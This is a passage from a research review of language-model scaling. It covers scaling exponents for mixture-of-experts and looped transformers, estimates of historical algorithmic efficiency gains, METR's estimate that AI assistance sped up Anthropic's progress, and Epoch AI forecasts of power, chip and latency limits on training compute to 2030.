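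They take this as support for their explanation that standard transformers waste a growing share of their layers as they get deeper. Larger models are usually deeper, so if this is right, the boundary operator's advantage should keep growing with size. But when they trained models twice as deep for their width, the advantage did not keep growing. We would expect this if the operator fixes a particular inefficiency and offers no further gain once it is fixed.

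The large run can't settle this, because Chen and colleagues had no standard transformer of that size to compare it with. The multiplier of 1.8 comes from two fitted curves, one of which had no data beyond about 10²⁰ FLOP. The forecast error is also large compared with the effect. If the reducible loss at that point was about 0.8, the growth in the multiplier from 1.6 to 1.8 changes the loss by only 0.01, a third of the forecast error. The run does show that the new design keeps improving at a larger scale. The projection to 10²⁵ FLOP extends a trend measured over two orders of magnitude by another five.

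The repeat on FineWeb-Edu makes a fluke less likely, but it used the same training recipes. A replication by another group would be more convincing, especially if the people tuning the standard transformer expected it to win.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward step in most layers with many separate networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model can therefore store far more knowledge than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token, but it still needs enough memory for all the experts.

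In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group measured how much compute this saves. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They kept the computation per token fixed and varied the share of active experts from 100% (a dense model) to 0.8%. The lowest share gave the lowest loss at every budget.

Granularity, meaning how finely the model divides its parameters among experts, has a best value. Using many small experts lets the router combine them in more ways, but beyond a certain point the loss rises again. In these experiments, the best experts had an inner width of about a sixth of the model's width. When the router spread tokens unevenly, fewer and larger experts worked better. Having one shared expert that processes every token also helped.

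Tian and colleagues combined these results in a formula for the compute multiplier over a dense model. At the best granularity, with A as the active share and C as the training compute, it simplifies to approximately

multiplier = (A + 0.016)^(−p), with p = 0.076 × log₁₀C − 1.03

The power p increases with compute, so the same degree of sparsity yields a larger gain at higher compute. With 3.1% of experts active, the multiplier is about 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 at 10²² FLOP. It grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute. To match that growth, the dense model's exponent would have to be about 10% larger, which is twice the relative increase that Chen and colleagues found.

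They tested the formula by training a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token. They also trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took more than seven times the compute and finished with a slightly higher loss. This is good evidence for the size of the gain, but a test at one compute budget can't show whether the gain grows with compute.

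The evidence that the advantage grows comes from fits without a floor to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. As with xLSTM, leaving out the floor makes the better model's curve look flatter, so it would tend to hide a growing advantage rather than produce a false one. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 scaling law for mixture of experts by Krajewski and others that predicts a growing advantage. But fits without a floor extrapolate poorly, so any estimate from them for 10²⁵ FLOP is very uncertain.

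Other researchers treat sparsity as a change of coefficient. In *SMELT* (2026), a team from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere fitted the loss of mixture-of-experts models with

L = E + A(1 − S)^b/F^a + K/D^c

where S is the inactive share of the model, F is the training compute per token and D is the number of training tokens. Here A is a fitted constant, unlike in the previous formula. Greater sparsity makes the second term smaller, but it doesn't affect the powers of F and D, so two models that differ only in sparsity have the same scaling exponent. The equation fits models that are 85% to 97% sparse. The team left out dense models because including them made the fit worse, so the equation can't show whether going from dense to sparse changes the exponent. In theoretical work, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) looks at when adding experts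 mostly changes constants rather than exponents.

Even if the exponent is unchanged, a sevenfold saving is far larger than anything Chen and colleagues measured or projected. But developers already get much of that saving. Kimi K3, for example, activates about 4% of its parameters for each token. By Tian and colleagues' formula, even a model with almost no active experts would only raise the multiplier at 10²² FLOP from about 7 to about 14, so developers can't repeat the gain they got by moving from dense to sparse models.

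### Why studies of looping disagree

Looping saves memory but not computation, because running the same layers again takes as much computation as running new ones. Studies published in 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether looping is worthwhile, mostly because they held different things constant.

In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) held the number of parameters fixed. They first solved a problem with looped models, which often failed during training. Besides applying attention and feed-forward steps, each pass multiplies h by a matrix and adds the input again. If that matrix stretches h in some direction, h can grow out of control over repeated passes. Prairie and colleagues restricted the matrix so that it can only shrink h. Their models then trained reliably at five times the highest learning rate the unrestricted version could handle.

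They used this design to find the best way to spend extra compute on models with 140 million and 370 million parameters. The best number of passes grew as C^0.40 and the number of training tokens as C^0.78. At larger budgets, looping gave better results than spending all the extra compute on more text. A looped model with 770 million parameters did almost as well on CORE as an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion, which is useful for phones and other devices with little memory. But a developer with a bigger training budget would normally add parameters too, and the comparison kept the ordinary models at a fixed size.

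Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, let the size vary. All their models in the main experiment ran 20 layers per token, but the looped ones had fewer distinct layers and reused some of them. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 116 runs with an effective number of parameters in place of the real one:

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_loop

where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_loop counts the looped ones and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, another pass would be as good as a new block of layers, and if it were 0, it would be worthless. The fitted value was 0.46, which makes four passes through one block worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A four-pass model with 410 million parameters therefore performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

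In the main runs, the four-pass models had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary transformers with the same compute. In a test with about 20 times as much compute as the largest main run, the difference was 0.061. As the curve flattens, it takes more and more compute to make up the same difference in loss, so looping was falling further behind in terms of compute.

Better connections between passes can reduce this penalty. When Schwethelm and colleagues added hyperconnections, which keep two parallel versions of h and mix them between passes, φ rose to 0.65. Two-pass models then matched or beat the ordinary transformer at some budgets, although the ordinary transformer did not have hyperconnections.

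Chen and colleagues' results suggest that in their models, too, the connections matter more than the looping. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a model with two tied passes and no growth has a multiplier of about 1.26, almost the same as the 1.25 from the boundary operator alone. With fresh text, the best fixed number of passes was between one and two. Looping helps more when a model trains on the same text many times, because it adds depth without adding parameters that can memorize the text.

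Looping does better in *SMELT*, where the models are mixtures of experts. The team ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the model narrower to offset the extra computation. They added experts to replace the parameters lost by narrowing it. In one pair of models, the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and the number of experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. The looped and ordinary models also needed the same amount of memory for their context. Running the layers three or four times still beat the ordinary model, but by a smaller margin than running them twice, because the model had to be even narrower.

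They compared 96 matched pairs of results from models with up to 54 billion parameters. At 97% sparsity, the looped design saved an estimated 6.8% of training compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 14.7% at 10²¹. Its fitted exponent was 0.250, about 5.5% higher than the ordinary mixture of experts' 0.237. Chen and colleagues, a different group using different models, report a similar relative increase. A lower floor can't explain the result, because each design's floor was fitted separately and the looped design's was slightly higher.

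This support is useful but far from decisive. Fits with a higher floor usually also have a larger exponent. The 95% intervals for the two savings, 4% to 14% and 8% to 25%, overlap, and the interval for 10²² FLOP runs from 0 to 51%. The exponents are also more than twice those in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so differences between the two studies' data and methods affect the exponent far more than either architectural change does.

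Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, argue that the gain from extra passes has a limit. Their equation replaces the power r^φ with a quantity that rises quickly over the first few passes and then levels off. They fitted it to dense models with up to eight passes and used it to predict the loss with 16. The typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the power law. The limit is higher in sparse models, probably because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass.

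If the limit is real, looping can multiply a model's effective size by at most a constant factor at a given level of sparsity. Looping would then improve only the coefficient, and the growing savings in *SMELT* would need another explanation. A better coefficient is enough for many uses. When Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi matched training compute, a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters did as well on reasoning tests as an ordinary one with 2.9 billion.

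### Optimizers can change the slope too

An optimizer usually changes the coefficient. AdamW, long the default, sizes each parameter's adjustment using that parameter's own history. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together, about equally strongly in every direction. Its advantage of about 40% over AdamW across scales, mentioned in the first section, depends on adjusting the training settings correctly as models grow. With an exponent of 0.111, that advantage is equivalent to lowering the coefficient by less than 4%.

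Chen and colleagues found that this gain also depends on how the models grow. Muon's advantage over AdamW stayed constant when they made models wider at a fixed depth, but it shrank with scale when they made models both wider and deeper, as is normally done. Muon may therefore work less well in deep networks. If so, a laboratory that measured its benefit on small models would overestimate its benefit on large ones.

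This also makes the result for the boundary operator harder to interpret. All eight families in the main experiment used Muon, and the operator's advantage grew only when the models became deeper. The exponent may look better partly because the operator compensates for Muon's weakness in deep networks, so a transformer trained with AdamW might gain less from it.

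## How much have efficiency gains extended the trend so far?

Developers have gotten more from the same hardware by changing the architecture or optimizer, and also by finding better text, better training settings and a better balance between model size and data. Estimates of the combined gain range from about twofold to sixfold a year, which is comparable to the growth in training compute. But most of the gain up to 2023 probably came from two changes that became more valuable as models grew, so it is hard to say how fast efficiency would improve if training runs stopped getting bigger.

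### Counting efficiency as extra compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. A year later, it trains another with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and new methods that need a third as much compute to reach the same loss. Matching the second model with the old methods would take 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so effective compute has grown twelvefold in a year.

The table shows how this affects the pace of progress. It uses the exponent of one sixth from the first section, which means that reducible loss halves with every 64-fold increase in effective compute.

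| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute, if physical compute grows fourfold | Years to halve reducible loss | Years to halve it with physical compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 3.0 | never |
| 2 times | 8 times | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 times | 12 times | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 6 times | 24 times | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The last column assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing, which is the most disputed part of the subject.

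### Estimates from past models

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to the 231 that had enough information. In this version, each parameter and training token becomes more valuable each year. Their preferred model found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.4 down to 1.8 times a year. Using the same approach, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had found a similar rate for image recognition, with better algorithms alone doubling effective compute about every nine months.

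On the language-model trend, algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Hardware and spending contributed more to that growth than algorithms did.

Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure too literally, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large. Better methods and bigger budgets also tended to arrive together, so a statistical fit can easily misattribute the effect of one to the other. They could barely distinguish a steady efficiency gain from a change in the scaling exponents using their data, because versions of their statistical model with changing exponents fitted almost as well.

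A newer estimate is more than twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. This is the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in size but not in training recipe, and they found three suitable families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) gives a saving of about six times a year.

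This figure depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a gain of four times a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20 times, and statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. The figure is also broader than the 2024 estimate, which covered only prediction loss. Every model that advanced the frontier in this dataset after late 2024 was a reasoning model, so the sixfold gain includes the benefits of reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues also assume that k is constant, meaning that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, but they had too little data to test this.

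### The compute behind Claude

Estimates like these depend on how much compute each model used, which companies rarely disclose. In December 2026 Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the compute used for its models.

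The disclosure says "most", which allows exceptions. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov says that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. An upper limit for a single year also can't show how fast efficiency has improved.

An outside estimate of efficiency gains could be wrong if observers' errors about compute change over time. If they overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated rate of improvement would not change. But suppose they were right about a 2024 model's compute and guessed three times too high for its 2026 successor. They would then attribute too much of the improvement to compute and understate the efficiency gain by a factor of three over two years, or about 1.7 per year.

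### Where did the 22,000-fold gain come from?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical efficiency gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, swapping out one part of a model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and several components of a small transformer. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

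The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts that a modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes in one model, it needed 7.9 times less. They then multiplied this by published estimates for improvements they had not tested: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for data and about 1.6 for tokenizers. The total was about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

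They attribute this to having measured at the wrong scale. They trained families of LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so halving the reducible loss would take about 31,000 times the compute with the LSTM and 1,700 times with the transformer. At these exponents, the transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so a modest lead in small experiments becomes very large in big ones.

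A "retro" transformer, with four components returned to early versions, had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as practically the same as 0.093, and conclude that improvements to the transformer since 2017 saved a roughly constant share of compute. The difference is about 4.5%, nearly as large as the increase discussed in the previous section, which Chen and colleagues reported for their growing transformer. Whether such a change counts as a steeper curve depends on how far one extrapolates. Over ten orders of magnitude of compute, it would raise the multiplier almost threefold.

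The other gain that depended on scale came from switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The Kaplan rule wasted more compute at larger budgets. The switch doesn't change the exponent of the best possible curve, because it only corrects a mistake that kept developers from reaching that curve. The table shows how the gains combine at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the study takes as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The shares are of the logarithm of the total gain.

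| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

A total gain of 3,360 times works out to about 2.1 times a year. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original figure of 22,000. Better data or many small improvements might explain the gap, but the original figure may also have been too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill, who argues that correcting for the link between compute and better methods could lower it about tenfold.

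### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest transformers in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the curves' losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 times. Two changes would still account for most of the gain, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

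The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. However, they used passages of only 128 tokens, which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from distant context. Longer passages would probably have widened the gap.

A higher floor could also make the LSTM's curve look flatter. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor separately for each architecture, each estimate was close to 1.9. This is some evidence that the exponents really differ, but models this small have losses far above the floor, so these estimates are imprecise.

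These results also mean that the yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a dense transformer, because they assume mixture of experts saves a factor of two in compute at every scale. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, in which that saving grows with compute, the improvement over a dense transformer would be about 15% a year.

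Small developers have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have become only about 20 times as efficient over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware under Moore's law.

### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly compared the progress from model recipes with the progress from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe and a public dataset to represent the best public practice. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and a trained classifier filtered it for quality. Patel and Han then paired recipes with datasets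 from different years and trained models on them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The models were compared on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that mostly use multiple-choice questions, because each dataset favours its own kind of text and comparing loss would have been misleading. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

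Architecture could still have mattered a lot over the longer history. Every recipe in the comparison is a transformer, so the comparison excludes the switch to transformers, which is the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account. It also excludes mixture of experts, because the final recipe, OLMo 2, is a dense model. By Tian and colleagues' formula, activating 3.1% of the experts would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, even at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If that gain multiplied with the rest, the model improvements would be worth a factor of about 13, matching the data improvements. The combined gain might be smaller, since Gundlach and colleagues' ablations show how much gains can overlap.

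The small scale probably also hides some architectural gains. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible. A large run can fail because its gradients explode, its memory runs out or its chips spend too long waiting for data. A method that prevents such a failure doesn't help a small run that would have succeeded anyway, but a run on 100,000 GPUs may fail without it.

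The gains from better data may shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity and learns more from carefully chosen text. A large model can absorb much more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison, made at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. That comparison predates UltraFineWeb, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 12, but it suggests caution about applying that figure to frontier models.

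The choice of test may also overstate the gains from data, because a filter that selects text likely to raise benchmark scores could improve answers to easy multiple-choice questions more than it improves the model's general abilities. Repeating the experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, with harder tests and a mixture-of-experts recipe, would show whether the ratio of data gains to model gains holds.

### Would efficiency keep improving on fixed compute?

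If the largest gains come from methods that work better at scale, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress by halting the growth of both training runs and the gains from existing methods. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers could miss new methods that help only at large scale.

This matters a great deal for research on a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Whether that could happen depends on how much efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort. If growing training runs have inflated past efficiency gains, forecasts based on those gains will overestimate how quickly efficiency would improve with fixed compute.

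Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the inflation is small. In his made-up example, mixture of experts saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. Crediting its discovery with the whole factor of 4 would count many years of growth in compute as algorithmic progress.

He argues that companies probably don't measure progress that way, because they compare new models with last year's methods. In another invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To find the gain at fixed compute, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that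 smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times. Growing compute has therefore inflated the reported gain by only about a third.

Measured exponents give results similar to his numbers, which prove nothing by themselves. When compute triples between two comparisons, an innovation as dependent on scale as the transformer was would inflate the reported gain by a factor of about 1.5. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a factor of about 1.1 for mixture of experts. Yearly measurements should therefore be much less distorted than the 22,000-fold total, which compares recent transformers with pre-transformer methods.

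The correction covers methods that companies have already found, so it can't show how many new ones they would find during a long period without growth in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, acknowledges that progress might be much slower if useful algorithms emerge only at scales nobody has yet reached. Research also uses compute for experiments, so a lack of chips could slow it even if every good idea worked at small scale. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which would replace his invented figures with measured ones.

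### AI-assisted research

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace since October 2025, which is the best evidence that efficiency gains can speed up without a matching speed-up in compute. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, whose staff also examined internal data on compute and staffing, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

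That interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible reason is that the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, which would make its later progress look too fast. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

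If capabilities do grow twice as fast while compute grows at its old pace, efficiency must account for all of the increase. In the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues, frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year, of which efficiency contributed about 0.30. Doubling the total while compute's contribution stays the same would require 0.85 points from efficiency, almost three times as much. By their formula, that equals an efficiency gain of about 160-fold a year, far above the tenfold gains that Davidson has heard rumoured. A figure this high probably means that benchmark scores measure compute savings poorly when reinforcement learning is bringing rapid gains.

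Anthropic's coding data points in the same direction as METR's estimate. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is generous because AI can easily produce verbose code.

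Davidson thinks the METR evidence counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, which is that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. The evidence does not show that progress could continue on fixed compute, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

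AI assistance may be especially useful for improving data. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in datasets came from filtering the text differently, training a model on it and seeing whether it did better, a process automated researchers could repeat. These tests take little compute with small models, but the best filter for a small model may not be the best one for a frontier model.

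## How much further can training compute grow?

Efficiency gains may depend on training runs continuing to grow. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, power and data behind AI, forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, a step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Chip and power supplies have since grown about as fast as Epoch expected, or faster. But Epoch also assumed that training runs would get much longer and that a developer would use most of its chips for training, and recent evidence suggests both assumptions were wrong.

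### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI first extrapolated the growth of the largest training runs, which had reached about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP after six more years. Epoch then estimated how much power and how many chips a single developer could obtain by 2030, and how large a training run those resources would support.

| Possible limit | What one developer might have in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
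|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency (explained below) | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time. Epoch AI also estimated a ceiling for training data, with an even wider range.

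The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

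Few single sites could supply that much power, so the forecast assumed that training would be spread across linked data centres in different regions. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. If capacity grew by 15% a year, it would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would need about 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

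Money alone can't quickly raise these figures, because a new transmission line takes about ten years and new US power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Gas and solar plants themselves can take less than two years to build, and Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips would cost only about 40% as much as the chips.

The main bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and the speed of new chips to improve by 44% a year. Together, these rates imply that the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. In the median projection, one developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so power seemed likely to run short before chips.

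### Power and chips since 2024

The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is close to the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the model, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Our World in Data. Fourfold yearly growth from mid-2024 would have led to about 10²⁷. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 update that Google DeepMind commissioned, kept the forecast roughly unchanged, at about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

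Single sites reached the low end of the 2030 power range four years early. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest as Amazon's New Carlisle site, run for Anthropic, with about 1.04 gigawatts for computing hardware. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have about 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, or about 2.7 with cooling. These figures come largely from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

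Going from 1.04 to 2.26 gigawatts by mid-2028 would mean doubling about every 16 months, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record has recently doubled every 10 months. But total power is growing faster than the forecast's central estimate. AI computing already drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, compared with the 30 gigawatts Epoch AI had expected to be available for it in the US by 2030.

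The site with the most computing power is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If its chips ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, a 100-day training run using the whole site would use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. By early 2028 Meta's Hyperion should have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

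That would still be ten times too small. But the record for computing power at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. If that pace continued from Hyperion, one site could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days by early 2030. If growth were 2.5-fold a year, this would take until the second half of 2030. Epoch AI expects the largest machine of 2030 to need 9 gigawatts of power, based on the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the performance of leading machines was doubling every nine months.

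Chip supply looks better. In the 2024 forecast, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within the range the forecast implied. If the cumulative total sold grew at that rate, it would pass 100 million before the end of 2027. Even at 50% a year, it would do so by the end of 2029.

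New capacity was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when Nvidia was increasing production of the H100, but its growth has since slowed. It may have slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher rate of 3.3-fold a year, but this is for total capacity since 2022, which includes the 2023 surge. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to the same rate.

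Some of the growth may also have come from taking factory capacity from other products. Epoch AI had expected about a fifth of the most advanced silicon wafers to go to AI data centres. Morgan (2026) reports in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that by July 2026 AI chips brought in about a third of revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. AI chips' share of wafers is probably lower, because they are unusually profitable. But even a one-third share can grow at most threefold, so later growth would have to come from new factories and better chips.

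### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips, the speed of a training run is limited because some of the work must happen in order. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, computes how its parameters should change and updates them. The next step uses the updated parameters, so it can't start until the update is finished. Within a step, extra chips can share the work inside each layer, but the layers must still run in order because each one needs the output of the one before it. The backward pass then goes through them in reverse.

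Epoch AI counts four matrix multiplications that must happen in sequence in each layer, or eight including the backward pass. Starting and running each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however many chips share it, and the chips in one server need another 9.2 microseconds to exchange results. The eight multiplications for each layer therefore take about 110 microseconds, which Epoch AI rounds up to 120.

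Suppose a developer trains for nine months with batches of 60 million tokens, the size that GPT-4 is rumoured to have used. A model with 700 trillion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or 233 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough to go through about 830 layers. This is the largest model that could be trained in nine months under Epoch AI's rule that the number of layers grows as the cube root of model size. Training it would take about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

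Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. The training program uses the text in a batch to estimate how to adjust the parameters, and more text makes that estimate less noisy. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is already so good that doubling the batch hardly reduces the number of steps. Nobody knows what the critical batch size would be for such a model. Epoch AI speculates that it grows with the cube root of model size, which would raise the limit on training compute about tenfold.

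With a fixed batch size, the ceiling follows from the same reasoning. The number of steps is proportional to N/B, where N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size, and the time per step is proportional to t·N^(1/3), where t is the latency per layer. The total can't exceed the length of the run, T, and compute is proportional to N², so

largest possible C ∝ (T × B/t)^(3/2)

Halving the latency or doubling the batch size raises the ceiling 2.8-fold. Signals between servers take longer than signals within one. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of 300 million H100s would have a latency of 400 microseconds per layer and a ceiling of 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the run lasted only two months, the ceiling would fall to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still more than three times the forecast for 2030.

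The wall matters more for growth beyond 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At fourfold yearly growth, training compute would reach 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP only two and a half years later. Developers could then push the wall back with faster connections, larger servers or models with fewer, wider layers. Looped transformers would bring it closer, because they add sequential steps.

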